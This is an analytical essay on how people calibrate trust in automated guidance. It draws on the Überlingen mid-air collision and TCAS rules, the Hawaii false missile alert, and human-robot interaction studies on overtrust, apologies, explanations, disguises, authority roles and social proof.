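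The international rules were also unclear. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets them, had warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but the warning was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its operating procedures let pilots use their "best judgement" and did not cover the case of a controller and TCAS giving opposite instructions. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, says that Americans tended to blame the Russian pilots because US regulations already put TCAS first. He considers this unfair because ICAO had not settled the question.

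The crews' training also differed. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator and scored more than 90% on a test. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course on TCAS, but their airline had no simulator equipped with it. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, so they seldom flew with it switched on in airspace where it mattered. The commander had made 12 such flights that year and the instructor four, and according to the airline neither had ever received a real advisory.

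The pilots had no bad experience with TCAS to react to, so false alarms, a common cause of disuse, do not explain their decision. The BFU assumed that they would have followed the advisory if the controller had not already told them to descend. If so, everyone might have survived had he spoken ten seconds later, and the order of the instructions mattered more than the crew's opinion of automation.

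### How the rule became explicit

In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey resolution advisories, whether a controller's contrary instruction came before, during or after the advisory. The only exception was when complying would be too dangerous. In 2004, the BFU asked for uniform rules requiring pilots to respond to an advisory at once and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Under ICAO's current procedures, pilots are to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

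The ban on manoeuvring against an advisory is stricter than the duty to follow it, because going the opposite way may cancel all the separation created by the other aircraft's manoeuvre. If the crew ignores the advisory and flies level, the other aircraft's manoeuvre still creates some separation, roughly 700 ft in this case. Germany's published guidance already made this distinction before the accident. Pilots could decline to manoeuvre if they had positively identified the other aircraft and judged that they did not need to, but they were never to manoeuvre against the advisory.

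Under the rule, pilots defer to TCAS. The BFU accepted that the pilot in command keeps the final responsibility, but held that in such a situation the crew has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. The two TCAS units had exchanged altitudes and coordinated directions, whereas the controller did not know about the advisories and the crew did not know what the Boeing was doing. Clarifying the matter by radio would have used up the time needed for the manoeuvre.

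A second argument for the rule does not depend on TCAS being better informed. A crew's safest choice depends on what the other crew does, and neither has time to ask. If all pilots follow TCAS, each crew can predict the other's response. A pilot who uses discretion instead, even with excellent judgement, becomes unpredictable to the other crew, who may be counting on the advisory being followed. The BFU therefore held that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it.

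The collision should not have come as a surprise. Albright describes an incident seventeen months earlier, on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided over Japan in almost identical circumstances, although both had received proper advisories. The rule was still unclear at the time of the collision.

The problem continued after the rule was made clearer. On 10 June 2011, an Airbus and another aircraft passed near Bern, Switzerland, with 50 ft of vertical and 0.6 nautical miles of horizontal separation. According to a summary of the Swiss investigators' report that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, a controller's clearance had brought the aircraft together, and one crew began to follow its advisories but then switched to the controller's instructions. This account is second-hand, and one incident cannot show how often crews comply, but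 it suggests that a controller's instructions can still lead pilots to abandon an advisory they have started to follow.

The other remedy is to show controllers the advisories, and the BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way of transmitting them to the ground automatically. A controller who can see that the Tupolev has an advisory to climb has no reason to tell it to descend, so the crew would not have to choose between the advisory and the controller.

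### The false missile alert in Hawaii

It is less clear that people should follow an official warning when the warning is wrong. On the morning of 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent a false alert to phones and broadcasters throughout the state. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to seek shelter immediately and ended with the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* describes 38 minutes of confusion and fear before the agency sent a correction through the channels that had carried the alert. The agency had announced on social media after 13 minutes that the alert was false.

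Hawaii's false missile alert began with a drill. An FCC official told the Senate Commerce Committee that the recording used to start the drill contained the text of a real missile alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL", along with the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE". One employee took it for a real emergency and sent the alert, while others working that morning understood that it was an exercise, according to Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018). NextTV's *FCC: Human Error, Lack of Safeguards Led to Hawaii's False Alarm* reports that the FCC could not tell from its preliminary investigation whether the employee had really been confused or had sent the alert by accident while knowing about the drill.

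In either case, one person could warn the whole state because the agency did not require a second officer to confirm a missile alert before it went out, according to Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error and poor safeguards*. A misunderstanding between two supervisors had also left the drill without enough supervision. The state's own investigation found that poor software design and weak management controls contributed too, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

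The slow correction was a separate failure. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that US Pacific Command, the military headquarters responsible for notifying Hawaii of a real missile, quickly established that there was none. But the state had no plan for correcting a false alarm, so for the rest of the 38 minutes people's phones still showed an official warning that the authorities knew was wrong.

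Residents who took shelter responded reasonably to the alert. It came from a state agency on a channel reserved for emergencies, so it was good evidence of danger, and ordinary people have no means of detecting a missile. Even a resident who thought there was only a 1 in 100 chance that the alert was genuine would have been sensible to go into the nearest solid building for half an hour, since doing so was a minor inconvenience and might have saved their life. Riskier responses, such as driving across town at high speed, need much stronger evidence to justify them because they create new dangers.

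The FCC advised agencies to stop using the phrase "this is not a drill" in practice messages. The phrase is supposed to tell people that they don't need to question whether a warning is genuine. Staff who hear it during exercises learn that it may mean nothing, and members of the public who receive it with a false alert may learn the same. Congress also asked the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general to examine the role of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, whose system carries such alerts. The resulting report, *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (DHS OIG, 2018), recommended two improvements to the agency's oversight of the system.

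### Grounds for trust and time to check

The Boeing's crew had the strongest grounds for trust. They were supposed to follow TCAS according to both their manuals and their simulator training, nobody was telling them otherwise, and they had no better information of their own. They could not see that the other crew was disobeying its advisory until it was too late. Neither crew could judge the other aircraft's altitude or path from its lights on a moonless night at that height, and when the advisory sounded, each aircraft looked to the other crew about as large as a 2 mm object a metre away.

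The Tupolev's crew had reason to trust two sources that contradicted each other. They had 36 seconds, and the only useful check available was the TCAS display in front of them. It showed the Boeing's relative height and whether it was climbing or descending, but the display was small, and the controller had confused them by reporting traffic on their right when the Boeing was on their left. He also gave its height as 36,000 ft, although it had already descended about 400 ft. At about this time, the navigator remarked that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them. If he meant the Boeing, this was a strong reason to stop descending, but nobody acted on it. The crew would not have needed to work any of this out if they had settled before take-off which source took priority.

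Residents of Hawaii had less information than the Tupolev's crew but more time. For the first 13 minutes, no authoritative public announcement corrected the alert. After that, people could learn from the agency's social media that it was false, but those who relied on their phone's alerts had to wait another 25 minutes. The best course was therefore to take shelter first and check afterwards. The Tupolev's crew could not do this, because by the time they had checked, they would have been committed to climbing or descending.

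The employee who sent the Hawaii alert was in the best position to catch the mistake. He had heard a recording that contradicted itself, and colleagues nearby who knew it was a drill could have told him so in seconds. In Zurich, a second controller at the next desk could have watched the Boeing while the first dealt with the Airbus. In both cases, the people who received the guidance had little chance of discovering the error, but the institution could easily have caught it by assigning two people to the task.

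## How people respond to a system's errors and to what it says about itself

The Tupolev's crew had never received a real TCAS advisory, so they had no experience of their own to judge it by. People who use a machine every day soon gain that experience by seeing it work and sometimes fail. Some newer machines also give users explanations or apologies. Researchers have studied how these experiences and messages change trust, but much of their evidence comes from questionnaires, and people do not always act on the trust they report.

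### Four weeks with a feeding robot

In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach compared what people learn from using a robot themselves with what they learn from a demonstration and from other users. They asked 110 people, mostly students, to imagine going on a 28-day safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Each day, participants chose between a jungle trip, which came with a video of pictures and interesting facts, and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food.

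Before the trip, everyone watched a video in which the robot prepared food well or badly, and read customer reviews that were enthusiastic or disappointed. The robot then worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth week it failed three days in a row, and participants who chose the jungle on those days lost the cat.

Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. People also checked less often, falling from 3.2 times in the first week to 2.3 in the third. Trust fell to 3.4 after the failures, but by then 64 of the 110 imaginary cats had died. The video and the reviews had much less lasting influence. Each participant appears twice in this table, once for the video and once for the reviews.

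| What participants saw first | Trust before the trip | Trust after one week | Cats that died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful video | 6.5 | 7.6 | 64% |
| Failed video | 3.5 | 6.8 | 52% |
| Good reviews | 5.3 | No significant difference | 61% |
| Bad reviews | 4.7 | No significant difference | 55% |

The failed video, in effect an early error, lowered trust in the robot by three points before the trip, but after a week of successful feeding the gap had shrunk to 0.8. The video made no significant difference to how often people checked or how many cats died. After the failures, people who had read good reviews trusted the robot less than people who had read bad ones (3.0 against 3.9), perhaps because they had expected more.

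Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people treat the robot as they would a new acquaintance. It is sensible to judge an acquaintance for yourself, because you may get on well with someone others dislike. This makes less sense for a mass-produced feeding robot, which should work about as well in one kitchen as in another, so other owners' experience is good evidence.

The study's evidence that experience has a strong effect is more convincing than its evidence that the other factors have weak ones. The effect of the reviews on the number of checks narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference in deaths between the two videos was 12 percentage points, but with about 55 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 30 points in the same direction to 6 points in the other.

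Whether participants over-trusted the robot is also debatable. The researchers acknowledge the objection that anyone would trust a machine that had worked so many times. But three weeks without a failure is less evidence than it may seem, because a robot that fails on one day in 20 would still have such a run about a third of the time. Participants could also have protected the cat without knowing how reliable the robot was. The cat could go two and a half days without food, so checking every second day, or 14 times in all, would have saved it. Participants checked about 11 times on average, and more than half left a gap at the wrong moment. How often to check depends partly on how long a failure can go unnoticed before the harm is irreversible, and a good record does not lengthen that time.

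The cat was imaginary, so participants risked nothing by neglecting it. Pet owners lost slightly fewer cats than other people (51% against 63%), but this difference could be due to chance.

### What an error says about the next piece of guidance

The feeding robot gave no warning when it failed, so participants found out only if they checked. Many systems can also make the opposite error and raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, which is evidence about how reliable their alarms are rather than how reliable their silence is.

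Suppose one smoke detector never misses a fire but often goes off when somebody makes toast, while another never sounds without a fire but misses one fire in ten. When the first detector is silent, people can be confident there is no fire, but its alarm is weak evidence of one. When the second sounds, they should leave at once, but its silence is less reassuring. Someone who reacts to a missed fire by trusting the second detector less in every respect may hesitate the next time it sounds, although its alarm has never been false. People also tend to see false alarms more than failures to detect fires. Everyone in the building hears a false alarm, but a detector that can't detect fires can go unnoticed for years if there are no fires.

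An error in one task may also be weak evidence about another, because the two may depend on different parts of the machine. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 Virginia Tech students work with a four-legged robot that carried an arm and a small screen. In one task, the students built a wall of foam bricks and the robot fetched the bricks they lacked. In the other, it went to the storage area and reported how many bricks remained. Both tasks require the robot to navigate, but only fetching requires it to pick things up. Its count may therefore still be accurate after it drops a brick, but getting lost casts doubt on both tasks. The volunteers in the 2016 corridor experiment faced a similar problem, because they did not know why the robot had made its detour.

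The researchers scripted a failure in each task and asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. The share who said yes fell from 90% after the first failure to 63% after the second. People who changed their minds often remarked that the robot had made two errors in two simple tasks.

The tasks were simple by human standards, which can mislead people judging a robot's errors. People who struggle with easy tasks usually struggle with harder ones of the same kind, but this is less true of machines. Ullrich and colleagues point out that a robot may be unable to do something that looks easy to a person if its designers did not provide for it. An error on an easy task is therefore good evidence that the robot will make the same error again, but weaker evidence about how well it can do other tasks.

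People also overestimate machines by assuming that success at one task carries over to others. Ullrich and colleagues describe Tesla drivers who, after seeing the car's driver-assistance system cope well on ordinary roads, took their hands off the wheel or played games, although the system required them to be ready to take over. The researchers compare this to assuming that an excellent driver must also be an excellent pilot. When such a system then fails at something it was never meant to do, users may conclude that it is no good at anything.

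### A healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory

An error is harder to deal with when the user cannot tell whether it has happened. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online a video filmed from the viewpoint of someone with a healthcare robot at home. The robot says that it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 pm. Asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants said they would take the medication at 4 pm, 53 said they would take it at 5 pm, one would not take it, and nine gave another answer.

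Participants also named the most likely cause of the disagreement. The four most common answers went with very different decisions.

| Most likely cause, according to the participant | People | Would follow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| A clock or time-zone change | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| The robot, such as a malfunction or wrong information | 35 | 16 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the robot's information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

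Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards over-trust, because 28 of the 70 people in the last two rows would follow a robot that they suspected of being faulty or altered. However, these 70 people were less than half as likely to follow it as those who blamed the user, so their suspicions seem to have strongly influenced their decisions. Alternatively, the decision may have come first, since participants chose a time before they gave their reasons. Someone who had just chosen 5 pm might then look for something wrong with the robot.

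Some of the 28 may have had good reason to follow the robot. The robot-related causes included an update to its settings, and a relative who changes a medication schedule may be correcting it. Participants also did not know whether taking this medicine an hour early would do any harm. The memory they were asked to weigh was a fictional stranger's, which most people would doubt more readily than their own. In real life, the obvious response would be to check the prescription, but participants could give that answer only by choosing "other".

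The study also tested whether an explanation helps. When the user questioned the time, the robot gave half of the participants details from its records, mentioning an iPad and the family's shared account. For the rest, it only stated the time. With the explanation, the share who blamed the user fell from 50% to 22%. The share who thought somebody else had changed the information rose from 5% to 35%, which is useful because it tells the user whom to ask.

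The share who would follow the robot also fell, from 69% to 59%, but the drop was not statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that transparency did not measurably influence decisions. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect. If hearing the explanation did not alter how often people with each suspicion followed the robot, the change in suspicions would have reduced following by about 15 percentage points. A study with 88 people in each condition would miss an effect of that size nearly half the time.

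The trust questionnaire predicted decisions poorly. On a scale from 0 to 7, people who chose the robot's time rated its performance at 4.7 on average, while those who chose the remembered time rated it at 4.3, and the difference was not significant. People's theories about what had gone wrong were much more closely related to what they said they would do. However, participants were only responding to a video and did not take any medicine.

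### Apologies and promises

After each failure, the robot in the brick experiment displayed a sad face and played a spoken apology with a request for a second chance. Naderi and colleagues measured trust on a 100-point scale. In the delivery task, trust rose from 65 to 77 when the robot succeeded, fell to 57 when it failed and returned to 66 after the apology. In the counting task, trust fell from 74 to 54 and recovered to 62. The researchers calculated that participants regained 44% of the lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second.

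No comparison group saw the failure without the apology, so some of the recovery in trust may have come from people's annoyance wearing off rather than from the apology.

The answers to individual questions are more concerning. Ratings of how friendly and communicative the robot was recovered most, which is understandable after an apology. But in the delivery task, ratings of its competence and consistency also rose, from the low 50s to the low 60s, although the robot had done nothing in the meantime to show competence. If the apology caused this, participants were treating good manners as evidence of reliability. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, however, the apology in the delivery task reduced trust further, and several said that on a noisy building site they would rather the robot corrected its mistake. Five people are too few to show that sceptics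 in general react this way.

Speech may have a similar effect even when it is not an apology. *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots* (2022) reports a first experiment in which people trusted a robot with faulty gaze behaviour as much as one that behaved normally. The researchers suspected this was because the robot spoke during part of the experiment. Their overall results support this explanation. People trusted a robot less when it seemed faulty, but speech prevented almost all of that loss, even though it did not repair the fault.

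These are all changes in what people reported, but there is evidence that words can also change what people do. In the evacuation experiments by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, a well-timed statement could persuade participants to follow a robot that had already broken their trust. The timing may matter a lot. Naderi and colleagues always played the apology soon after the failure, so their results do not show whether it would have worked better just before the robot's next attempt, when people had to decide whether to rely on it again.

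Researchers often call the recovery of trust "trust repair" and treat it as a success. It is a success if the failure was a one-off or somebody has since fixed the cause. Otherwise the robot is as likely to fail as before, and people who trusted it less after seeing it fail had learned something useful. An apology gives them no reason to trust it more. A promise to do better is credible if, for instance, a technician has corrected the robot's map, but then the robot could report the correction instead.

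Forgiving a robot is also easy when little is at stake. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) built several trust-calibrating strategies into a guessing game with a humanoid robot, in which participants risked losing a chocolate. People who have just followed a robot the wrong way in a fire may be less forgiving, or may have no time to listen to it.

### Explanations, confidence displays and admissions of limits

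Robots that explain themselves tend to receive higher ratings. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), participants in the high-transparency condition reported more trust, more acceptance and less anxiety. The differences were modest, at 0.3 to 0.44 standard deviations for moral trust, acceptance and anxiety. The researchers were testing a transparency questionnaire and took this pattern as a sign that the questionnaire worked. Whether the extra trust was a good thing depends on how well the robot performs.

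In *Here's Looking at You, Robot*, participants in a laboratory debated a robot about the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person off a bridge would save several others. They rated the robot as more competent when a screen showed additional information. The screen may have made the robot's reasoning easier to follow, but that reasoning could still be wrong.

An explanation can therefore lead people to trust a system more than they should. Wang and colleagues, drawing on Wagner and Robinette's 2021 chapter on transparent robots, *An explanation is not an excuse*, suggest that people accept a machine's instructions because accepting is easier than questioning. A fluent explanation may be enough to persuade someone who would rather not question the instructions. An explanation is more useful when it includes something that would look different if the guidance were wrong, as the details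 about the iPad did.

The same test applies to confidence displays, which show how likely the system's guidance is to be right. Suppose a robot is right 70% of the time, and its user, relying on their own judgement, has a 70% chance of being right on any trip. The display accurately reads 90% on half of the trips and 50% on the other half. If the user follows the robot only when the display reads 90%, they will be right 80% of the time, which is better than either could do alone. A display that read 70% on every trip would be just as accurate, but it would not help the user decide when to follow the robot. One that always read 90% would leave the user worse off than no display if it led them to follow the robot when their own judgement was better.

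A manufacturer can give users a general warning not to rely on a system outside its intended purpose, but Ullrich and colleagues doubt that such warnings have much effect after weeks of good experience with the system. They discuss making a machine fail harmlessly at regular intervals instead. For example, a coffee machine could pour too much water about every third time, so that its owner learns to watch it. They concede that this would annoy customers and damage the manufacturer's reputation, and they consider subtler signs of imperfection more realistic, such as bad grammar in a system that talks.

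Neither idea would calibrate trust very well. A deliberate failure shows users that the machine can fail but not when it is likely to, and bad grammar doesn't indicate whether a robot can find an exit. Ullrich and colleagues also note that small quirks can make a product more likeable, so the imperfections might increase trust. They did not test either proposal.

Naderi and colleagues recommend that robots on building sites back up their reports with photographs, confidence scores and time stamps. They did not test this, but photographs have an advantage over both apologies and confidence scores, because a worker who can see the remaining bricks can count them instead of trusting the robot's count.

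## How labels, roles, appearance and other people signal reliability

Someone who meets a robot for the first time has no record of its errors and usually no photographs to check its reports against. They have to judge it by social cues, such as the words on its side, its assigned job, its looks and manner, where it stands and what other people do around it. Experimenters can change how people respond to a robot by adding such cues without making it better at its task, and a careless or dishonest manufacturer could do the same.

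### How hard a cue is to copy

A cue is evidence of reliability only if reliable systems have it more often than unreliable ones. Suppose half of all guide robots are reliable, and 90% of the reliable ones are labeled "Emergency Guide", but only 10% of the unreliable ones are. A visitor who sees the label can be 90% confident that the robot is reliable. But if the label costs a few dollars to print and 80% of unreliable robots have it too, seeing it should raise the visitor's confidence only from 50% to 53%.

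An expensive cue is informative only if it is harder to produce for an unreliable system than for a reliable one. A humanlike body may be expensive, but it costs the same whether or not the robot can find an exit. A record of 100 successful fire drills in a row is much better evidence, because a robot that fails three times in ten has practically no chance of achieving it. Its maker would have to improve the robot or forge the record.

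Cues that are easy to fake can still be informative when nobody has a reason to fake them. Anyone could copy the sign on a museum cloakroom, but visitors are right to believe it because hardly anyone would gain from putting up a false one. The sign would become weaker evidence if thieves learned that people hand their coats to whoever stands under it.

### A delivery robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested how much a false identity would help a robot get into two Harvard student residences. On several evenings in March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot by a card-access door. A hidden operator drove the robot and had it ask approaching people to let it in. Signs at the doors discouraged residents from letting others follow them inside, and a recent email had warned students about thieves who got in this way.

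Some people met the plain robot. For others, the researchers disguised it as a courier for Robot Grub, a fictional food-delivery company. It carried a box of cookies from a well-known local shop in a clear container engraved with the company's name, and told people it was making a delivery. In a third version, the plain robot stood inside and asked to be let out.

| Robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
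|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

People on their own let the robot in four times as often when it was disguised, but the disguise made little difference to groups, most of which let the plain robot in too. Creating the company took only an engraved box, some cookies and a simple website, and a thief could have done the same. Labels and uniforms of this kind are therefore weak evidence of reliability wherever someone has a motive to copy them. In the 2016 evacuation experiment, several participants said the robot's lit "Emergency Guide Robot" sign made it seem more legitimate, although the sign was just as easy to make.

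It is less clear whether the disguise made people trust the robot. Many people who met the plain version said they did not know what it was for. Nobody who met the delivery version gave that as a reason for helping or not helping, and almost all of them thought it was delivering cookies. The disguise may mainly have explained why the robot was there, which gave people a reason to hold the door. The researchers also changed the robot's appearance, cargo and words together, so people might have helped a plain robot just as often if it had simply said it was making a delivery.

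Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as over-trust, which seems too broad. One resident admitted she let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. She may have created a security risk, but her behaviour shows little about whether she thought the robot was safe. Trust probably played some part, because people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot, though they gave these ratings after meeting it.

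Most people who said that the robot might be a bomb helped it anyway. People helped the robot in 87% of the encounters in which a bomb came up, compared with 51% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. Helpers therefore had more reason to mention a bomb, and some may have thought of one only when asked.

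According to *automaton we trust*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, Booth was troubled that only one person had considered whether the robot was authorised to enter. This was presumably the member of a group who asked it, "Do you have swipe?", meaning an access card. The question was a good one because a working card is much harder to copy than a company name. The robot just repeated its request, and the group let it in.

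### What a robot's location shows

A robot inside a secure building might seem trustworthy because somebody must have let it in. At the dormitories, any resident could have done so. If each person walking alone had a 19% chance of letting in the plain robot, it would have had an 87% chance of getting in after asking ten of them. The delivery version would have had a 94% chance after asking two. The next resident to see the robot inside might have assumed the university had put it there, because the building requires a card.

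Humans can exploit the same weakness. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 test at American airports in which undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

The version in which the robot asked to leave comes closest to testing whether people trust a robot more because it is already inside. People on their own were twice as likely to help it leave as to help it enter, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that people were equally likely to do either, but with only 26 people in the comparison, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because letting a robot out is less of a security risk than letting it in.

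An unauthorized robot can get into a building more easily than it can stay there. A hospital's staff would probably question a strange robot within days, so one that has its own charging station and that the nurses greet by name almost certainly has permission to be there. But permission to be there for some purpose, such as carrying laundry, doesn't mean the robot has any information about evacuation routes.

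### Roles given to a robot

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that their robot became an authority figure in the smoke-filled corridor. But putting a robot in charge can make people less willing to take its advice. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, compared two roles for Pepper, a humanoid robot, in an experiment with 32 people. In difficult attention and memory tasks, participants gave an answer, heard Pepper's suggestion and then gave a final answer.

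For half the participants, Pepper was the experimenter. It called them into the room and told them to sit, while Saunderson watched through a camera. For the others, Saunderson ran the experiment and said Pepper was there to help.

Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the robot Pepper persuaded around 60% of both men and women when it was a helper, but around 25% of men and 45% of women when it was in charge. With only 16 people in each role, the gap between men and women is uncertain. Saunderson suggested that men felt threatened by a robot in authority, but called this speculative.

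The researchers had expected the robot in charge to be more persuasive, as human authorities usually are. Saunderson's main explanation is that an authority needs legitimacy. People have to feel that they share its goals and that it can achieve them, which is difficult with a robot they have just met.

Another explanation is that a human vouched for the helper. *Authoritative Robots*, a proposal about how robots might acquire authority, argues that they usually get it from a person, such as the experimenter who introduces them. When Pepper was the helper, a researcher who was clearly responsible for the experiment stood beside it. When Pepper was in charge, participants looked around for a human, and most were visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes. They may have minded the lack of a responsible person more than taking orders from a robot. The researchers could have tested this by having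 Saunderson introduce Pepper as the one in charge.

Pepper also controlled small sums of money, and people followed its suggestions more when it rewarded correct answers than when it penalized wrong ones. Saunderson and Nejat explain this with prospect theory, according to which people avoid risks when they stand to gain and accept them to escape a loss. If participants saw Pepper's answer as safer than their own, they would rely on it more when they could earn a reward. However, the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes the rewards as coming first and the penalties second. If everyone had them in that order, people might have become less interested in Pepper's advice as the session went on.

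These results are compatible with the corridor experiment. The participants who worked with Pepper were solving puzzles in a safe setting and already had their own answers. The people in the corridor had met their robot through human researchers, much like the participants who met Pepper as a helper.

A robot can easily be made to announce that it is in charge, so the announcement is very weak evidence that it is reliable. An introduction by someone the user can identify and question is harder to fake. A nurse who tells a patient to follow a robot to the X-ray department will have to answer for it if the robot gets lost. But the nurse's instruction is good evidence about the robot only if the nurse knows how well it works.

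### Humanlike looks and manner

A robot's movements could in principle reveal something about what it can do. If its head moves in response to its cameras, turning toward an exit may show that it has detected the exit. But a manufacturer could also program the head to turn every few seconds regardless of the camera input, and a visitor could not easily tell the difference.

Some researchers study such cues because they might make people comply. Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012), in *Designing persuasive robots*, explored how robots might persuade people through vocal cues and nonverbal cues such as gaze and gesture. They gave fire evacuation as an example of a situation in which a robot's success would depend largely on persuasion. That assumes the robot's directions are correct. If they are wrong, better gestures may lead more people into danger. Young (2021), in *Danger! This robot may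 be trying to manipulate you*, similarly warns that humanlike design can make social robots dangerously persuasive.

However, looking somewhat human does not make a robot as credible as a person. Finkel and Krämer (2022), in *Humanoid Robots*, showed 338 people a one-minute video about a German education reform. The presenter was a person, a humanoid robot or a smart speaker, and the information was either true or false. Participants rated the humans as more trustworthy and better-intentioned than either kind of machine. They rated the humans as only slightly more competent than the humanoids, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, and the difference in competence between the humans and the smart speakers was not statistically significant.

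Participants considered even the humanoids rather machinelike, so a more lifelike robot might have done better. More troublingly, false information did not significantly reduce the speakers' credibility, although 47 people in a preliminary test had rated the false text 44 points less credible than the true one on a 101-point scale. People can apparently doubt a message without thinking much worse of the speaker. If they do the same with a guide robot, they may notice that one direction is odd and still follow the next.

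Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, found that people gave more weight to a robot's judgement than to a human's. Each of their 75 participants estimated lengths on a touchscreen, saw a partner's estimate and could then move their own answer towards it. They believed the partner was another person, a humanoid robot called iCub or a computer, but the same algorithm produced all the partners' estimates. Participants moved their answers furthest when they believed the partner was iCub. The difference was largest at the start and shrank as they saw more of iCub's answers, although nobody told them which were correct.

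The two studies may have reached opposite results because they asked for different kinds of judgement. People may expect a robot to be good at measuring lengths, and its intentions hardly matter for that task, but they matter more when it talks about politics. Zonca and colleagues also measured what people did with the advice, whereas Finkel and Krämer asked what people thought of its source.

We also cannot be sure that iCub's humanlike appearance caused the effect, because only the people in the robot group met their partner beforehand, and the data on human and robot partners came from separate earlier studies. The extra influence was not necessarily over-trust either. The algorithm was fairly accurate, so the people who followed it most may have improved their answers most.

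A robot's manner seems to have a clearer effect on whether people feel it cares about them than on whether they think it is competent. In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) had 40 people discuss personal concerns with Navel, a robot that interpreted cards from a fortune-telling deck, in three conversations of four to five minutes each. For half the participants, Navel had a lively face, spoke warmly, used their name and recalled earlier topics. For the others, it kept a neutral face and spoke impersonally.

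People who met the warm robot scored about three quarters of a standard deviation higher on affective trust, the belief that it cared about them. They also scored about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive trust, the belief that it was competent and reliable, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Affective trust also grew between the first and third conversations, while cognitive trust barely changed. Everyone got the cards in the same order, so affective trust may have grown because the later cards led to more comforting conversations.

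Participants also became more certain of their trust ratings after the second conversation, although they had not seen whether Navel's advice was good. Familiarity can apparently make people more confident in their opinion of a robot without giving them better evidence for it.

Ning and colleagues say that they held the robot's competence constant, but this is not quite true of its memory, because recalling what someone said ten minutes earlier is a real ability that a robot without it would struggle to imitate. A warm voice and a smile, by contrast, are as easy to give to a bad robot as to a good one. Remembering a person's name is harder to fake, but it is evidence only of memory, which has little to do with finding a fire exit.

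### What other people do

Other people's behaviour can be much better evidence than a label or a smile, because they may know something the visitor doesn't. How much better depends on whether they decided for themselves. Suppose a visitor has no idea which of two exits is safe, and each of the ten people ahead has a 60% chance of choosing correctly on their own. If all ten independently go left, the odds that the left exit is safe are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. If the first person chose and the other nine followed, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, even though the visitor sees ten people going left in both cases.

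Inaction spreads in a similar way. In an experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), people filled in questionnaires in a small room, alone or in groups of three, while white smoke came through a vent. A psychology textbook from the college CNM reports that anyone raised the alarm in only three of the eight groups, even after smoke had filled the room. If the people in each group had acted independently, this result would mean that each had only about a one in seven chance of reporting the smoke. It is more likely that people saw two others calmly writing and concluded that the smoke was harmless, while the others may have been drawing the same conclusion from them.

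The presence of others does not always stop people from helping. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a later study of video recordings from three places, in which somebody intervened in about 90% of public conflicts, and intervention was most likely when the most bystanders were present. This may be partly because a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent. A larger crowd can also be more likely to include someone who helps, even if each person is less likely to help.

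The same arithmetic partly explains why groups at the dormitories let the plain robot in far more often than people on their own did. Only one member of a group has to open the door. The groups averaged about 2.4 people, so if each person had acted independently with the 19% chance of someone walking alone, about 40% of groups would have let the robot in. The actual figure was 71%, though the 19% comes from only 16 people and may be too low. Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by company and kept their doubts to themselves. If so, the residents who opened the door, like the people who sat in the smoke, mistook their companions' silence for a sign that nothing was wrong.

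In the simulated evacuations by Wagner's group, most participants followed the crowd instead of the robot. That is reasonable if some people in the crowd might have seen the fire, but not if they are all following whoever ran first.

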